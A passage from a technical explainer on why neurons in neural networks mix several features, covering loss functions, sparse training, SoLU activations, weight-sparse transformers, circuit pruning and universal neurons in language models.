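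The example also differs from the two mixed neurons described earlier. Anthropic's sparse models could still distinguish each of those neurons' meanings, whereas the model in the example can't. The trained neurons therefore show that sparse activations don't guarantee neurons with a single meaning, but they don't confirm that ambiguity caused the mixing. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary, and Bricken and colleagues don't report how many neurons stayed mixed.

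### The same neuron under squared error

Squared error compares the predicted probabilities with a target that is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. If k tokens are still possible, each gets a probability of 1/k, and the error is

(1 − 1/k)² + (k − 1)/k² = 1 − 1/k

For a neuron that fires on k of n features, the average is

(k/n)(1 − 1/k) + ((n − k)/n)(1 − 1/(n − k)) = (n − 2)/n

The k cancels out, so the loss is the same for every split. With four features, it is ½ whether the neuron fires on A alone or on both A and B. This is why Bricken and colleagues think squared error needn't create the same preference for mixed neurons, and they rely on squared error when they train sparse autoencoders.

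When the features are not equally common, squared error can favour a clean neuron. Breiman proved that the best split under the Gini criterion, which corresponds to squared error, separates the most common class from all the others. For example, if A and B are each present on 30% of inputs, and C and D on 20% each, the best split separates either A or B from the other three.

| The neuron fires on | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
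|---|---|---|
| A | 0.755 | **0.457** |
| A and C | **0.673** | 0.480 |

Cross-entropy favours the mixed neuron and squared error favours the clean one, although the data are the same.

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, similarly found that they could make small networks more monosemantic without increasing the loss, by changing which of several solutions training reached. According to Bricken and colleagues, later work on more realistic tasks suggested that this result was specific to the original task.

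Squared error removes the preference for a mixed neuron only when superposition is impossible. Superposition does form in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, which are trained to minimise squared error.

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) gives a more realistic example. They trained an ordinary layer with 1,024 neurons, using squared error, to imitate an MLP layer with 8,192 neurons, only eight of which could be active at once. About 150 neurons of the large layer made up 80% of what a typical neuron in the small layer responded to. One small-layer neuron responded to body parts after "own", verbs after "they" and time expressions after "upon". The large layer had separate neurons for these. So changing the loss would not be enough to produce clean neurons if the layer is too narrow.

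### What happens with more neurons

The four-feature example rules out superposition but still has too few neurons. A single on-off neuron has only two states, so some of the four features must share a state, and the loss determines only which ones. To see how much depends on this shortage, we can add neurons while still allowing at most one to be active. A layer with N neurons then has N + 1 states, including the one where no neuron is active. The table gives the lowest possible losses for eight equally common features. In the second column, each neuron fires on one feature, and no neuron fires on the rest.

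| Neurons | Cross-entropy if every neuron is clean | Lowest cross-entropy with mixing allowed | Squared error in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.70 | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.125 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The training loss favoured a mixed neuron in the original example, but this advantage disappears at six neurons. With seven, every feature can have its own state, and putting two features on one neuron would raise the cross-entropy from 0 to 0.17, so the loss favours clean neurons.

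If several neurons can be active at once, the loss may be the same whether neurons are mixed or each respond to one feature. Two on-off neurons can distinguish four features with a binary code, in which each neuron fires on two of them. A layer with four neurons could use that code or have a separate neuron for each feature, and the loss would reach zero either way.

*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* (2024) describes informal experiments on small networks that computed absolute values or pairwise ANDs. Even networks wide enough to reach zero loss consistently learned polysemantic neurons. The paper suggests that this results from how training proceeds from random starting weights, which is closer to chance collisions than to the loss itself favouring mixed neurons.

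Bricken and colleagues conclude that architectural changes can't make a language model fully monosemantic, because language models don't train on squared error. Their example supports this only if the features worth representing outnumber the states available to distinguish them. That may be true of any language model of practical size, since language contains so many rare features. But such a shortage doesn't mean that most neurons must be mixed. With one active neuron per input, cross-entropy is lowest when the layer uses its states as evenly as possible, so sufficiently common features get their own neurons and rarer ones share. As the layer widens, rarer and rarer features can have their own neurons.

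Separating the rarest features barely lowers the loss, however. If two features that share a neuron each occur once in a million tokens, giving them separate neurons lowers the average loss by at most 2 × 10⁻⁶ × ln 2, or about 0.0000014. Noise in training could easily outweigh that, so a wide layer might keep some mixed neurons even though separating their features would slightly lower the loss.

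### Evidence from wider language models

There seems to be no published reply that works through the cross-entropy argument, but Korznikov and colleagues come close to testing its conclusion. Their sparse layer comes from a five-layer language model trained on short children's stories. After the ReLU, each MLP layer keeps the eight largest of its 8,192 activations and sets the rest to zero. This changes the architecture, but the model still learns by predicting the next token.

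To measure how clear the neurons were, they sampled 100 from each model. GPT-4o-mini described the text that activated a neuron most strongly, then used that description to classify 20 new examples, half of which activated the neuron. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Ordinary, with the same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
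| Ordinary, with the same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, eight active neurons | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

Making the ordinary model 32 times wider raised the score by only 0.10, while adding sparsity at the same width raised it by another 0.20. Korznikov and colleagues examined 20 random neurons from the sparse model by hand and found an understandable concept for each, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. A wide, sparse model can therefore have mostly clear neurons even when trained with cross-entropy.

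The result doesn't show that the model is fully monosemantic. The score gives more weight to strong activations, and ten inactive examples are a weak check for other meanings. Children's stories also contain far fewer features than general text, so 8,192 neurons may come closer to being enough. The comparison includes only one sparse model, so it can't show how much width affects whether neurons are mixed. If a shortage of neurons is the main problem, narrower models that are equally sparse should have more mixed neurons. Korznikov and colleagues have released models at seven widths, so other researchers could check this.

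Across 35 models, they found that reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required only about 2.3 times the width to keep the same loss, which is encouraging for wider models. The computation needed for so many neurons is a bigger obstacle. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, say that training very large sparse networks directly is computationally prohibitive. They instead use mixture-of-experts layers, and show that such a layer is equivalent to one large, sparse MLP. Their model predicted text better than GPT-2, and its neurons were more interpretable than features from sparse autoencoders.

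Evidence from a much larger mixture-of-experts model also suggests that scarcity matters. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked for neurons that detect particular two-word phrases, which are individually rare. For each phrase, they selected the neuron that best predicted it and checked whether the phrase appeared in the text that most strongly activated that neuron. It did for 20.1% of phrases in Gemma 4 26B A4B, but for almost none in ordinary dense models. The mixture-of-experts model has many more neurons, which could explain the difference, but Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't compare otherwise identical models.

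## Training or designing models for clearer neurons

Researchers have tried to make neurons clearer by changing how a network trains, which activation function it uses, and which connections it can have. Changing only the training is the most informative about ordinary networks, because it keeps their standard architecture. If such a network can have clear neurons without losing performance, then its architecture doesn't force neurons to be polysemantic.

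### Steering training toward clear neurons

Jermyn and colleagues kept the architecture of a small network fixed and changed which solution training found. The network had to recover 512 features from only 64 numbers. Each feature appeared on one input in 64, with a strength between 0 and 1, so about eight were present at a time. A fixed random matrix P compressed the list of features f into the input x = Pf, and the network computed

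h = ReLU(L₁x + b)

y = L₂h

where L₁ and L₂ are weight matrices and b holds the neurons' biases. Training minimised the squared difference between y and f. The hidden layer usually had 1,024 neurons, two for every feature, so a shortage of neurons couldn't explain any mixing.

To measure mixing, they presented the features one at a time and counted a neuron as monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response. Networks trained with different learning rates (the size of each training step) reached the same loss but differed greatly in how much their neurons mixed features. At the highest rate in one comparison, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the remaining four had nearly monosemantic neurons. At low rates, many neurons responded to most of the features.

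The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, while the most polysemantic ones had positive biases. A negative bias keeps a neuron from activating on weak input, which in this task is usually interference. With 64 input dimensions, the directions of two random features typically overlap by about 1/√64, or 0.125. Eight other active features together then shift a neuron's estimate of its own feature's strength by about 0.2. In one network that Jermyn and colleagues examined closely, the monosemantic neurons did not activate until their feature's apparent strength reached about 0.4, which removes most of that error.

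They used this pattern to steer training. They started the biases near −1, so low that no neuron fired. Such a network can't learn, because small changes to its weights don't affect its output. They therefore applied weight decay to the biases alone, which moved them slowly toward zero until some neurons began to fire and the network could learn. Halfway through training they switched the decay off so that it wouldn't affect the final solution. The resulting networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried, and their loss was about as low as before.

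The paper doesn't prove why the low start works. A plausible reason is that a neuron with a high threshold can fire only when its weights line up well with a feature that is present. The neuron could then become dedicated to the first feature that activates it, before other features have any influence.

An L1 penalty on the activations gave similar neurons at its best setting, but raised the loss when it was too strong. Starting the biases at negative values doesn't change the loss function, though it also needs careful tuning. If the biases rise too fast, they pass through the useful range before the network has learned the task, and more neurons end up polysemantic. This was a bigger problem when the network had to compute absolute values, because that took longer to learn. That task needed either slower decay or a higher learning rate, and the networks with clearer neurons also had a lower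 loss on it.

Adding neurons also increased the number of monosemantic ones, even after the layer had more neurons than features and the loss had stopped improving much. Steering slightly raised the loss in networks with 256 to 512 neurons and slightly lowered it in wider ones, which suggests that mixing is useful mainly when neurons are scarce. To reduce the computation that wide layers require, Jermyn and colleagues removed random connections before training. Even modest removal raised the loss so much that an ordinary dense layer performed better for the same amount of computation.

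### A group of mixed neurons with one job

Even the clearest networks kept some neurons that responded to nearly every feature. Networks with 64 input dimensions had 65 of these neurons at every learning rate shown. Those with 32 dimensions had 33, and those with 128 had 130.

These neurons have positive biases, which keep them in the range where a ReLU is linear. Together, they pass the compressed input to the output almost unchanged. Since the input has 64 dimensions and the output has 512, they can preserve only about 64/512, or 0.125, of each feature on average. Jermyn and colleagues measured the group's contribution at between 0.09 and 0.16 of a feature's strength.

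A monosemantic neuron outputs zero when its feature looks weak, but the feature might still be present, so the best estimate is slightly above zero. The group of neurons makes this small but useful correction for all 512 features at once. A linear map through 64 dimensions needs only about 64 neurons, which explains the group's size, although nobody has explained the one extra neuron.

A person who examined these neurons one at a time would find no clear meaning in any of them, but the group is easy to explain. Their mixing comes from the task, as in the multiplication example, so a wider layer would not remove it.

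The networks also show that one neuron per feature isn't always best. With a single ReLU neuron, the graph of the network's estimate against a feature's apparent strength can bend only once. With two neurons, the estimate can stay near zero for apparent strengths below about 0.4, rise steeply up to about 0.8 and then follow the apparent strength closely. When features were four times rarer, these thresholds fell to about 0.3 and 0.6, because interference was less common and lower apparent strengths were therefore more reliable.

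The method stops working when features are too common. Monosemantic neurons became less frequent once an average input contained more than about 16 features, and they had almost disappeared at around 128. Jermyn and colleagues also could not explain how the most polysemantic networks worked, even though they knew every feature in the data.

There is little evidence that steering works in language models. Bricken and colleagues raised doubts about more realistic tasks, and the toy tasks and networks here are much simpler than next-token prediction in a transformer.

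### Do clear neurons hurt performance?

Two groups have drawn opposite conclusions about whether researchers should encourage monosemantic neurons. Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*, proposed that large models perform well partly because they have fewer such neurons. When they turned off a neuron that responded to French text in each of three Pythia models, the loss on French rose, but by less in the larger models.

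A simpler explanation for that observation is that a larger model has more neurons, so several may respond to French, and losing one would matter less. The experiment doesn't show that the neurons in the larger models were more polysemantic.

To discourage monosemantic neurons during training, Wang and colleagues needed a score that they could calculate quickly. For a neuron with activation z on the current input, they used

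φ = (z − z̄)² / S²

where z̄ is the neuron's average activation so far and S² is its variance. A neuron that rarely fires but fires strongly gets a high score. This is a measure of how unusual an activation is, and it takes no account of what the neuron responds to. A neuron that fired rarely and strongly on both Korean text and academic citations would score as highly as one that fired only on French.

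For each batch of training data, Wang and colleagues picked the neuron with the highest score and replaced its activation with its average. They wanted later layers to rely on it less and earlier layers to activate it less. Simply replacing the value can instead increase the neuron's activation. Suppose a neuron averages 1 but outputs 7 for pictures of cats. If the network passes on 7 − 6 and treats the 6 as a constant, training will raise the 7 to, say, 8 to restore the missing signal. They instead passed on −7 + 8 and treated the 8 as a constant. The later layers still receive 1, but the only way to raise that value is to lower the 7.

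The improvements were small. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the language model BERT's average score rose from 79.6 to 80.2, or to 80.5 after tuning. In a model that forecasts rainfall, using the method during initial training reduced one measure of error by about 1.3%. Most of the other experiments used it only to fine-tune an already trained network.

The image experiments cast doubt on the proposed explanation. Wang and colleagues tested three sizes of Swin, an image classifier. For the largest, they measured the final accuracy and how much one training update changed the score of the selected neurons.

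| Treatment of the selected neuron | Average change in its score | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.003% | 85.1% |
| Replace its activation with a constant | +0.017% | 84.6% |
| Replace it, with training pushing the activation up | +0.044% | 85.1% |
| Replace it, with training pushing the activation down | −0.013% | 85.1% |

Accuracy did not follow the score. The treatment that raised the score most did not reduce accuracy, and the one that lowered it most did not improve accuracy without tuning. The changes were also tiny, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the small learning rate. The gains on other tasks may come from making networks less dependent on any one neuron, as dropout does, whether or not that neuron is monosemantic.

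Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, disputed the link between model size and monosemanticity. They estimated monosemanticity from each neuron's bias and the length of its incoming weight vector, using a formula that is exact only when mutually exclusive features share a plane. By this estimate, Pythia-410M was more monosemantic than Pythia-6.9B, but Pythia-1B was less monosemantic than Pythia-1.4B. The two largest GPT-2 models scored higher than GPT-2 medium, while the larger GPT-Neo-2.7B scored lower than all three. They concluded that size and monosemanticity had no consistent relationship, and cautioned that these models also differ in data and training.

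They then argued that monosemanticity helps. They found that direct preference optimisation, which fine-tunes a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, raised their estimate of monosemanticity in the early layers of GPT-2 models. Llama models have no bias terms, so for these Yan and colleagues instead measured how much activation patterns differed between inputs. When they added a penalty for similar patterns, the share of Llama 2 7B responses that GPT-3.5 judged to meet the criteria rose from 44% to 56% on a test about toxic text and from 11.1% to 22.2% on one about sycophancy. For Llama 3 8B, the score on toxic text rose only from 56% to 57%, and an ordinary L1 penalty reached 58%.

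These results may be useful for fine-tuning, but the measure can't detect monosemantic neurons. Rotating all of a layer's activation patterns together doesn't change the similarity between any two patterns, but it can turn clear neurons into mixed ones, as in the earlier example with two neurons and a 45-degree turn. A penalty on similar patterns therefore doesn't directly encourage features to align with neurons.

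Neither group counted how many neurons had one meaning before and after its intervention, so the dispute is still open. A fair test would compare language models with the same loss but different shares of clear neurons. The softmax linear unit experiments come closer, because they compare models that perform nearly equally well and have people judge the neurons.

### An activation function that favours single neurons

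Elhage and colleagues replaced the usual activation function in a transformer's MLP layers with one that makes neurons compete. Many transformers use GeLU, which for a single neuron with input x is roughly x multiplied by sigmoid(1.7x). The sigmoid is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on that neuron. A softmax linear unit, or SoLU, uses a softmax over the whole layer instead:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

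The softmax gives each neuron a share that grows exponentially with its input, and the shares add up to 1. A neuron with a large input therefore suppresses the others.

| Input | Approximate output | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0, 0) | A feature on one neuron keeps almost all its strength |
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (2, 0, 2, 0) | Large values suppress small ones |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) | A feature spread over four neurons shrinks to a quarter |

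SoLU shrinks the last input because its values are spread evenly across the neurons, not because it is a shorter vector than the first. The vector (2, 2, 2, 2) has the same length as (4, 0, 0, 0), but SoLU turns it into (½, ½, ½, ½), a quarter of its original length. A network can therefore send a stronger signal by putting a feature on a single neuron than by spreading it across several.

This made the neurons look much clearer but greatly reduced performance. SoLU models performed only about as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and the gap was larger for bigger models. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by adding a LayerNorm after the activation function. LayerNorm subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates and rescales the result to a standard size. With LayerNorm, SoLU models with up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters performed about as well as ordinary models,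 with any difference equivalent to at most a 5% change in model size. Results on other tests were also similar overall, though SoLU models were better at arithmetic and worse at trivia questions. Training took less than 1% longer.

Blinded raters judged 60 neurons from the ordinary model and 60 from the SoLU model at each of five sizes. In models with 1 to 40 layers, they found about 35% of neurons interpretable in the ordinary models and about 60% in the SoLU models. For the strictest rater, the share rose from about 20% to 60%. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so part of the improvement came from the LayerNorm.

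In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons from each model, this is a difference of about five neurons, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater may not recognise in one or two minutes, or that SoLU may work less well in very deep models. The ratings can't distinguish between these explanations.

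The clearer neurons still helped researchers learn what different layers of a language model do. Before SoLU, the team had made almost no progress in understanding the first MLP layer of any model. In the SoLU models, they found that many early neurons combine tokens into words. One, for example, fires on "ing" when it completes "Trending". Neurons in the middle layers respond to more abstract properties. One fires on numbers only when they count people. Late neurons often turn words back into tokens. One fires on "st" and makes "rag" more likely as the next token, to write "stragglers".

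### How the mixed features came back

The LayerNorm that restored performance also undid part of SoLU's effect. Every coordinate in SoLU's output has the same softmax denominator, and LayerNorm ignores the overall scale of its input. The denominator therefore cancels:

LayerNorm(SoLU(x)) = LayerNorm(x × exp(x))

For example, SoLU turns (0.1, 0.1, 0, 0) into about (0.03, 0.03, 0, 0) and (4, 4, 0, 0) into about (2, 2, 0, 0). LayerNorm then rescales both to roughly (1, 1, −1, −1). Someone looking only at SoLU's output would hardly notice the first pattern, but later layers receive it about as strongly as the second.

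Elhage and colleagues suspect that this creates two tiers of features. Those aligned with neurons dominate whenever they are present, while those spread over many neurons have a large effect only when no aligned feature is active, because LayerNorm then amplifies what SoLU suppressed.

They tested this on a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially when these described parts of the body. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples from across the neuron's range of activations, both before and after the LayerNorm. Unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm, mostly among the weak activations. This evidence is informal because he knew which examples came from before the LayerNorm and which from after, but the team had similar impressions of other neurons.

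The ratings missed this problem because they covered only the strongest examples and used activations from before the LayerNorm, while the rest of the model receives the activations after it. A rater could therefore correctly describe when a neuron fires strongly and still miss much of the information it passes on. Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU an improvement because it let them understand more features than before, but they warned that it might make the remaining features harder to find.

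"Softmax Linear Units" also describes the result as the first real, though circumstantial, evidence for superposition. Performance fell when SoLU suppressed mixed features and recovered when LayerNorm let them back in, as we would expect if a model needs them. But the researchers had originally added LayerNorm because they thought it might make training easier. That could account for part of the recovery, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

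### Cutting most of the connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI restricted connections instead of activations. A neuron in an ordinary transformer can read from and write to every coordinate of the residual stream. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has a handful of connections. Spreading a concept across many neurons would use up scarce connections, so training should favor keeping each concept in one place.

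Training begins with all the connections. After each update, the algorithm keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps falls gradually over about the first half of training. A connection can return if a later update makes its weight large enough. Training therefore determines which connections remain, whereas in the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues they were chosen at random and fixed from the start.

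The models learned to predict Python code. To see whether the models were easier to understand, Gao and colleagues looked for circuits in them that perform 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. One task was to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of units that could reach a loss of 0.15 with every other unit frozen at its average activation. That loss corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct answer. The units included MLP neurons as well as channels in the attention layers and residual stream.

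Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models with the same overall loss. In the quotation-mark task, the whole circuit had 12 units and nine connections. It works in two steps:

1. One MLP neuron fires on both kinds of opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to determine its type. It copies the type to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching mark.

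A second circuit counts how deeply a list is nested. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, and the model closes two lists at once if the average is high enough. If so, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model treat a nested list as flat. Gao and colleagues confirmed this in the full model and found the same weakness in ordinary models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment before the list made the model treat a flat list as nested. Correctly predicting new errors supports an explanation more strongly than a small circuit alone does.

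However, circuit size doesn't measure the share of neurons that are clear. When Gao and colleagues checked units from the quotation-mark circuit on all kinds of code, some were exactly monosemantic and others were not. Circuits for more complicated tasks often included several units that also did other work, though less than in ordinary models. They suggest that a little superposition may be useful even when connections are scarce, or that their models are still too narrow. Their layers have thousands of units, while large sparse autoencoders have millions.

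Some units also carried information in how strongly they activated. In the bracket task, one unit had three levels of activation, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. All three levels reflect nesting depth, but a description of only when the unit is active would leave out the difference between them.

### The price of sparse weights

Making a model sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making it wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gave smaller circuits and better predictions, so clarity and performance needn't always conflict. But this requires very large matrices of mostly zeros, which current hardware handles badly.

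Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. Graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying dense blocks of numbers. On an Nvidia H100, the circuits that do this are about 16 times as fast as the general-purpose ones, but they are hard to use when the nonzero weights are scattered. Better software could reduce the gap, but the team doesn't expect sparse models of this kind ever to match the efficiency of dense ones. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, still describes going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge.

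They therefore also tried using sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with learned translations between the two models' activations at each layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to its signal for a single one, then translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the quotation with a single mark. A similar test on when a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These are early results from four-layer models, and the explanation depends on how accurate the translation is.

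### Do pruned circuits match the full model?

Removing units to find a circuit can create a mechanism that the full model doesn't use. In 2026, a researcher repeated the experiments with models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits that looked interpretable, but several tests suggested that the circuits misrepresented the original models.

In one test, the circuit had to perform a nonsensical task: given text such as "when Rita went home," it had to predict "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. There was no reason for the full model to have learned this, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing between "she" and "he", needed about ten units. So a small circuit that performs well isn't enough to show that the model had a mechanism for the task.

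Pruning also changed what individual units did. In one circuit, a unit responded to female names after pruning but to male names in the full model. In another, an attention head that focused on the name in the full model gave equal weight to every word after pruning. The circuit still worked because it passed on only signals from names. Someone explaining the pruned circuit would therefore have misdescribed what the unit and the head do in the full model.

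Some pruned circuits followed a different rule from the full model. The task was to choose "him" or "her" in sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged ...", where the pronoun refers to the first person. In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. When both people had the same gender, many of the pruned circuits failed almost completely. The full model chose correctly in 81% of these cases, so it can't have relied on that shortcut.

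Normalisation may be part of the problem. Removing most units weakens the remaining signal, but the final normalisation layer scales it up again, so a few units that contribute little in the full model can determine the answer. Keeping the scaling at its original values made the circuits much larger. It also helped a larger model's circuits handle sentences with two people of the same gender, but made a smaller model's circuits worse at them.

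The criticism applies to the pruning method more than to sparse training. It also comes from tests on different models, and those tests mostly set removed units to zero instead of to their average. Gao and colleagues found that removing a circuit's units from the full model badly damaged its performance, which shows that the units matter but not that they play the same role in the full model as in the circuit. The bracket task gives stronger evidence, because the predicted errors appeared in the full model. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass a stricter test, which replaces activations with values from other inputs instead of an average. For now, the finding that sparse models have circuits one-sixteenth the size depends on a method that can find circuits the model doesn't use.

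### Is weight sparsity an architectural change?

Weight sparsity is arguably a training method. A weight-sparse transformer is an ordinary transformer in which most weights are zero, so the standard design could run it without modification. The training algorithm imposes the sparsity, without deciding in advance which connections will remain.

But a fixed limit on the number of connections also excludes most of the solutions available to a dense model, whereas an L1 penalty raises the training loss of some solutions without ruling them out. Weight sparsity therefore changes the architecture, if architecture includes which connections a model may have.

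Gao and colleagues' models differ from the standard design in other ways. At many points in the network, an extra activation function keeps only the largest quarter of the values. A separate table predicts the next token from the current one, so the sparse weights don't need to store common pairs. Most of the models also have no explicit information about token positions. Some of these changes directly affect clarity. A moderate limit on activations improved the trade-off between performance and circuit size, while a strict limit made it worse.

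The results therefore don't show that different training could give an ordinary transformer equally small circuits. They do suggest that sparse connections can make a model's activations sparser. As the team removed more weights, the residual stream activations became more concentrated in a few large values, even though nothing limited them directly.

### Experts made of a single neuron

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, reduced each expert in a mixture-of-experts layer to a single neuron. A gating network scores a large pool of neurons and selects the eight with the highest scores, and the layer adds up their outputs:

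output = Σ gᵢ (wᵢⁱⁿ · z) wᵢᵒᵘᵗ

Here z is the layer's input, gᵢ is the selected neuron's score, and the two w vectors are that neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. The full layer runs several such selections in parallel. The neurons have no activation function because choosing among them is already nonlinear. Adding one made predictions worse. A ReLU, for example, raised perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) from 18.2 to 21.1.

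This design needs much less computation than other wide, sparse models. Schug compared models of up to four billion parameters, giving every design the same number of arithmetic operations. This one predicted text better than ordinary MLP layers and about as well as other mixtures of experts. Even with equal operations, training times can differ because current hardware favours dense calculations.

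The evidence on interpretability comes from a much smaller model, with four layers, trained on children's stories. Schug recorded which neurons the gating network selected for each token and how strongly it weighted them. Similar selections often went with similar words. Names formed one group, and the selections for "dog" resembled those for other animals. In another experiment, he replaced the selections for a prompt such as "The turtle was" with those from a prompt about a different noun. This shifted the model's prediction toward the adjective that went with the other noun, but only moderately.

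These experiments examined combinations of neurons, so they don't establish whether any one neuron has a single meaning. Polysemantic neurons could also form combinations that relate to names or animals. Schug cites more direct evidence from Herbst and colleagues, who found that neurons in mixture-of-experts models tend to become less polysemantic as the models activate a smaller share of their experts.

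## Which neurons in ordinary models are clear, and how their share changes with size

Some neurons in ordinary language models seem to have one clear meaning, although nobody trained the models for clarity. Researchers have found these neurons by searching for ones that track a chosen feature, and by checking which neurons reappear in separately trained models. They have also used the second method to measure how the number of such neurons changes as models grow.

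### Searching for a feature in a few neurons

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a feature of the input from a model's activations. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) limited each probe to at most k neurons from one MLP layer. If a probe works well with k = 1, a single neuron can identify the feature. They searched for more than 100 features, such as the language of a passage or the tense of a verb, in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

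They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) with recall (the share of real instances that the probe finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The clearest neurons in the study respond to the context of a whole passage, and most of these are in the middle layers. One fires on French text and another on US patent documents. A third fires on the word "return" in the programming language Go, but not in other languages that use the same word. Setting the French neuron to zero hardly affected predictions on other text, but it raised the prediction loss on French. The increase was 8% in the smallest model and only 0.2% in the largest, which has over 40 times as many neurons.

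This is stronger evidence than reading the top examples, because it covers every token in the test passages and includes the effect on the output. But the French neuron also fires on French names in other languages, and many of the code neurons don't fire inside comments. Gurnee and colleagues call these neurons apparently monosemantic but say that proving it is extremely difficult, since a neuron may have a second meaning too rare to appear in a sample.

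Another neuron shows how a high score can mislead. It identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles made up less than half of the text on which it fired. The rest was section headings, which were too rare in the comparison text to lower the score. The neuron may well be clear, but "paper titles" is too narrow a description.

Many neurons in the early layers looked clear until the team checked more text. These are the compound-word neurons mentioned earlier, which identify phrases such as "social security" only in combination with one another. One of them responds to "prime factors" and to many unrelated phrases. In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest examples were German words beginning with "Schönhe", which don't show what else it responds to.

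Two-word phrases can share neurons without interfering with one another, because only one can end at a given position. The team also expected neurons shared in this way to have large incoming weights and strongly negative biases, and found this pattern mostly in the first quarter of the layers. But monosemantic neurons in Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks also had negative biases, so the pattern doesn't prove that a neuron is polysemantic.

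Some early neurons also respond to broad context. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, found hundreds of them in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, mostly by analysing the weights. Several attention heads in that layer act roughly like fixed averages over the preceding text, so one can calculate how much each earlier word adds to a neuron's input. For neuron 704, words such as "favour", "centre" and "BBC" push the input one way, and "favor", "center" and "Texas" push it the other, so the neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. But the calculation covers only how earlier words contribute when the current word is "the", so the neuron could also respond to other things.

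These searches can't show what share of neurons is clear, because the researchers looked for particular kinds of neuron. On average, identifying a feature took fewer neurons in the larger Pythia models, but the number hardly changed for parts of speech and compound words. Some features may need more neurons in a larger model, because neurons can split, as the one for hexadecimal text did. If a larger model has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting, a probe for capital letters will need several neurons, even though each is clear.

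### Neurons that reappear in other models

Another approach doesn't require choosing the features in advance. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights. They expected neurons that appear in every model to be more likely to be monosemantic.

The study matched each neuron in one model with the neuron in each of the other models whose activations correlated with it most closely over 100 million tokens. From each of these correlations, it subtracted the best correlation found after randomly mixing the other model's neurons. A neuron counted as universal if this difference, averaged across the other models, was above 0.5. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) were universal. The share was about 4.2% in GPT-2 Small and 1.3% in Pythia-160M.

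These percentages depend heavily on the cutoff. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on five GPT-2 Small models partway through training. At their last checkpoint, 5.7% of neurons passed a cutoff of 0.5, 11.3% passed at 0.4, and 2.4% passed at 0.6.

Most universal neurons are silent most of the time and occasionally fire strongly, as you would expect of a neuron for a single rare feature. Gurnee and colleagues usually found a clear interpretation for the ones they examined. The most common type fires on one word or part of a word. Others fire when the previous token contains a comma, at certain positions in the text, on medical writing, or on places in Canada. For 18 of the 26 letters, they found a neuron that fires most strongly on the letter by itself and more weakly on tokens that begin with it.

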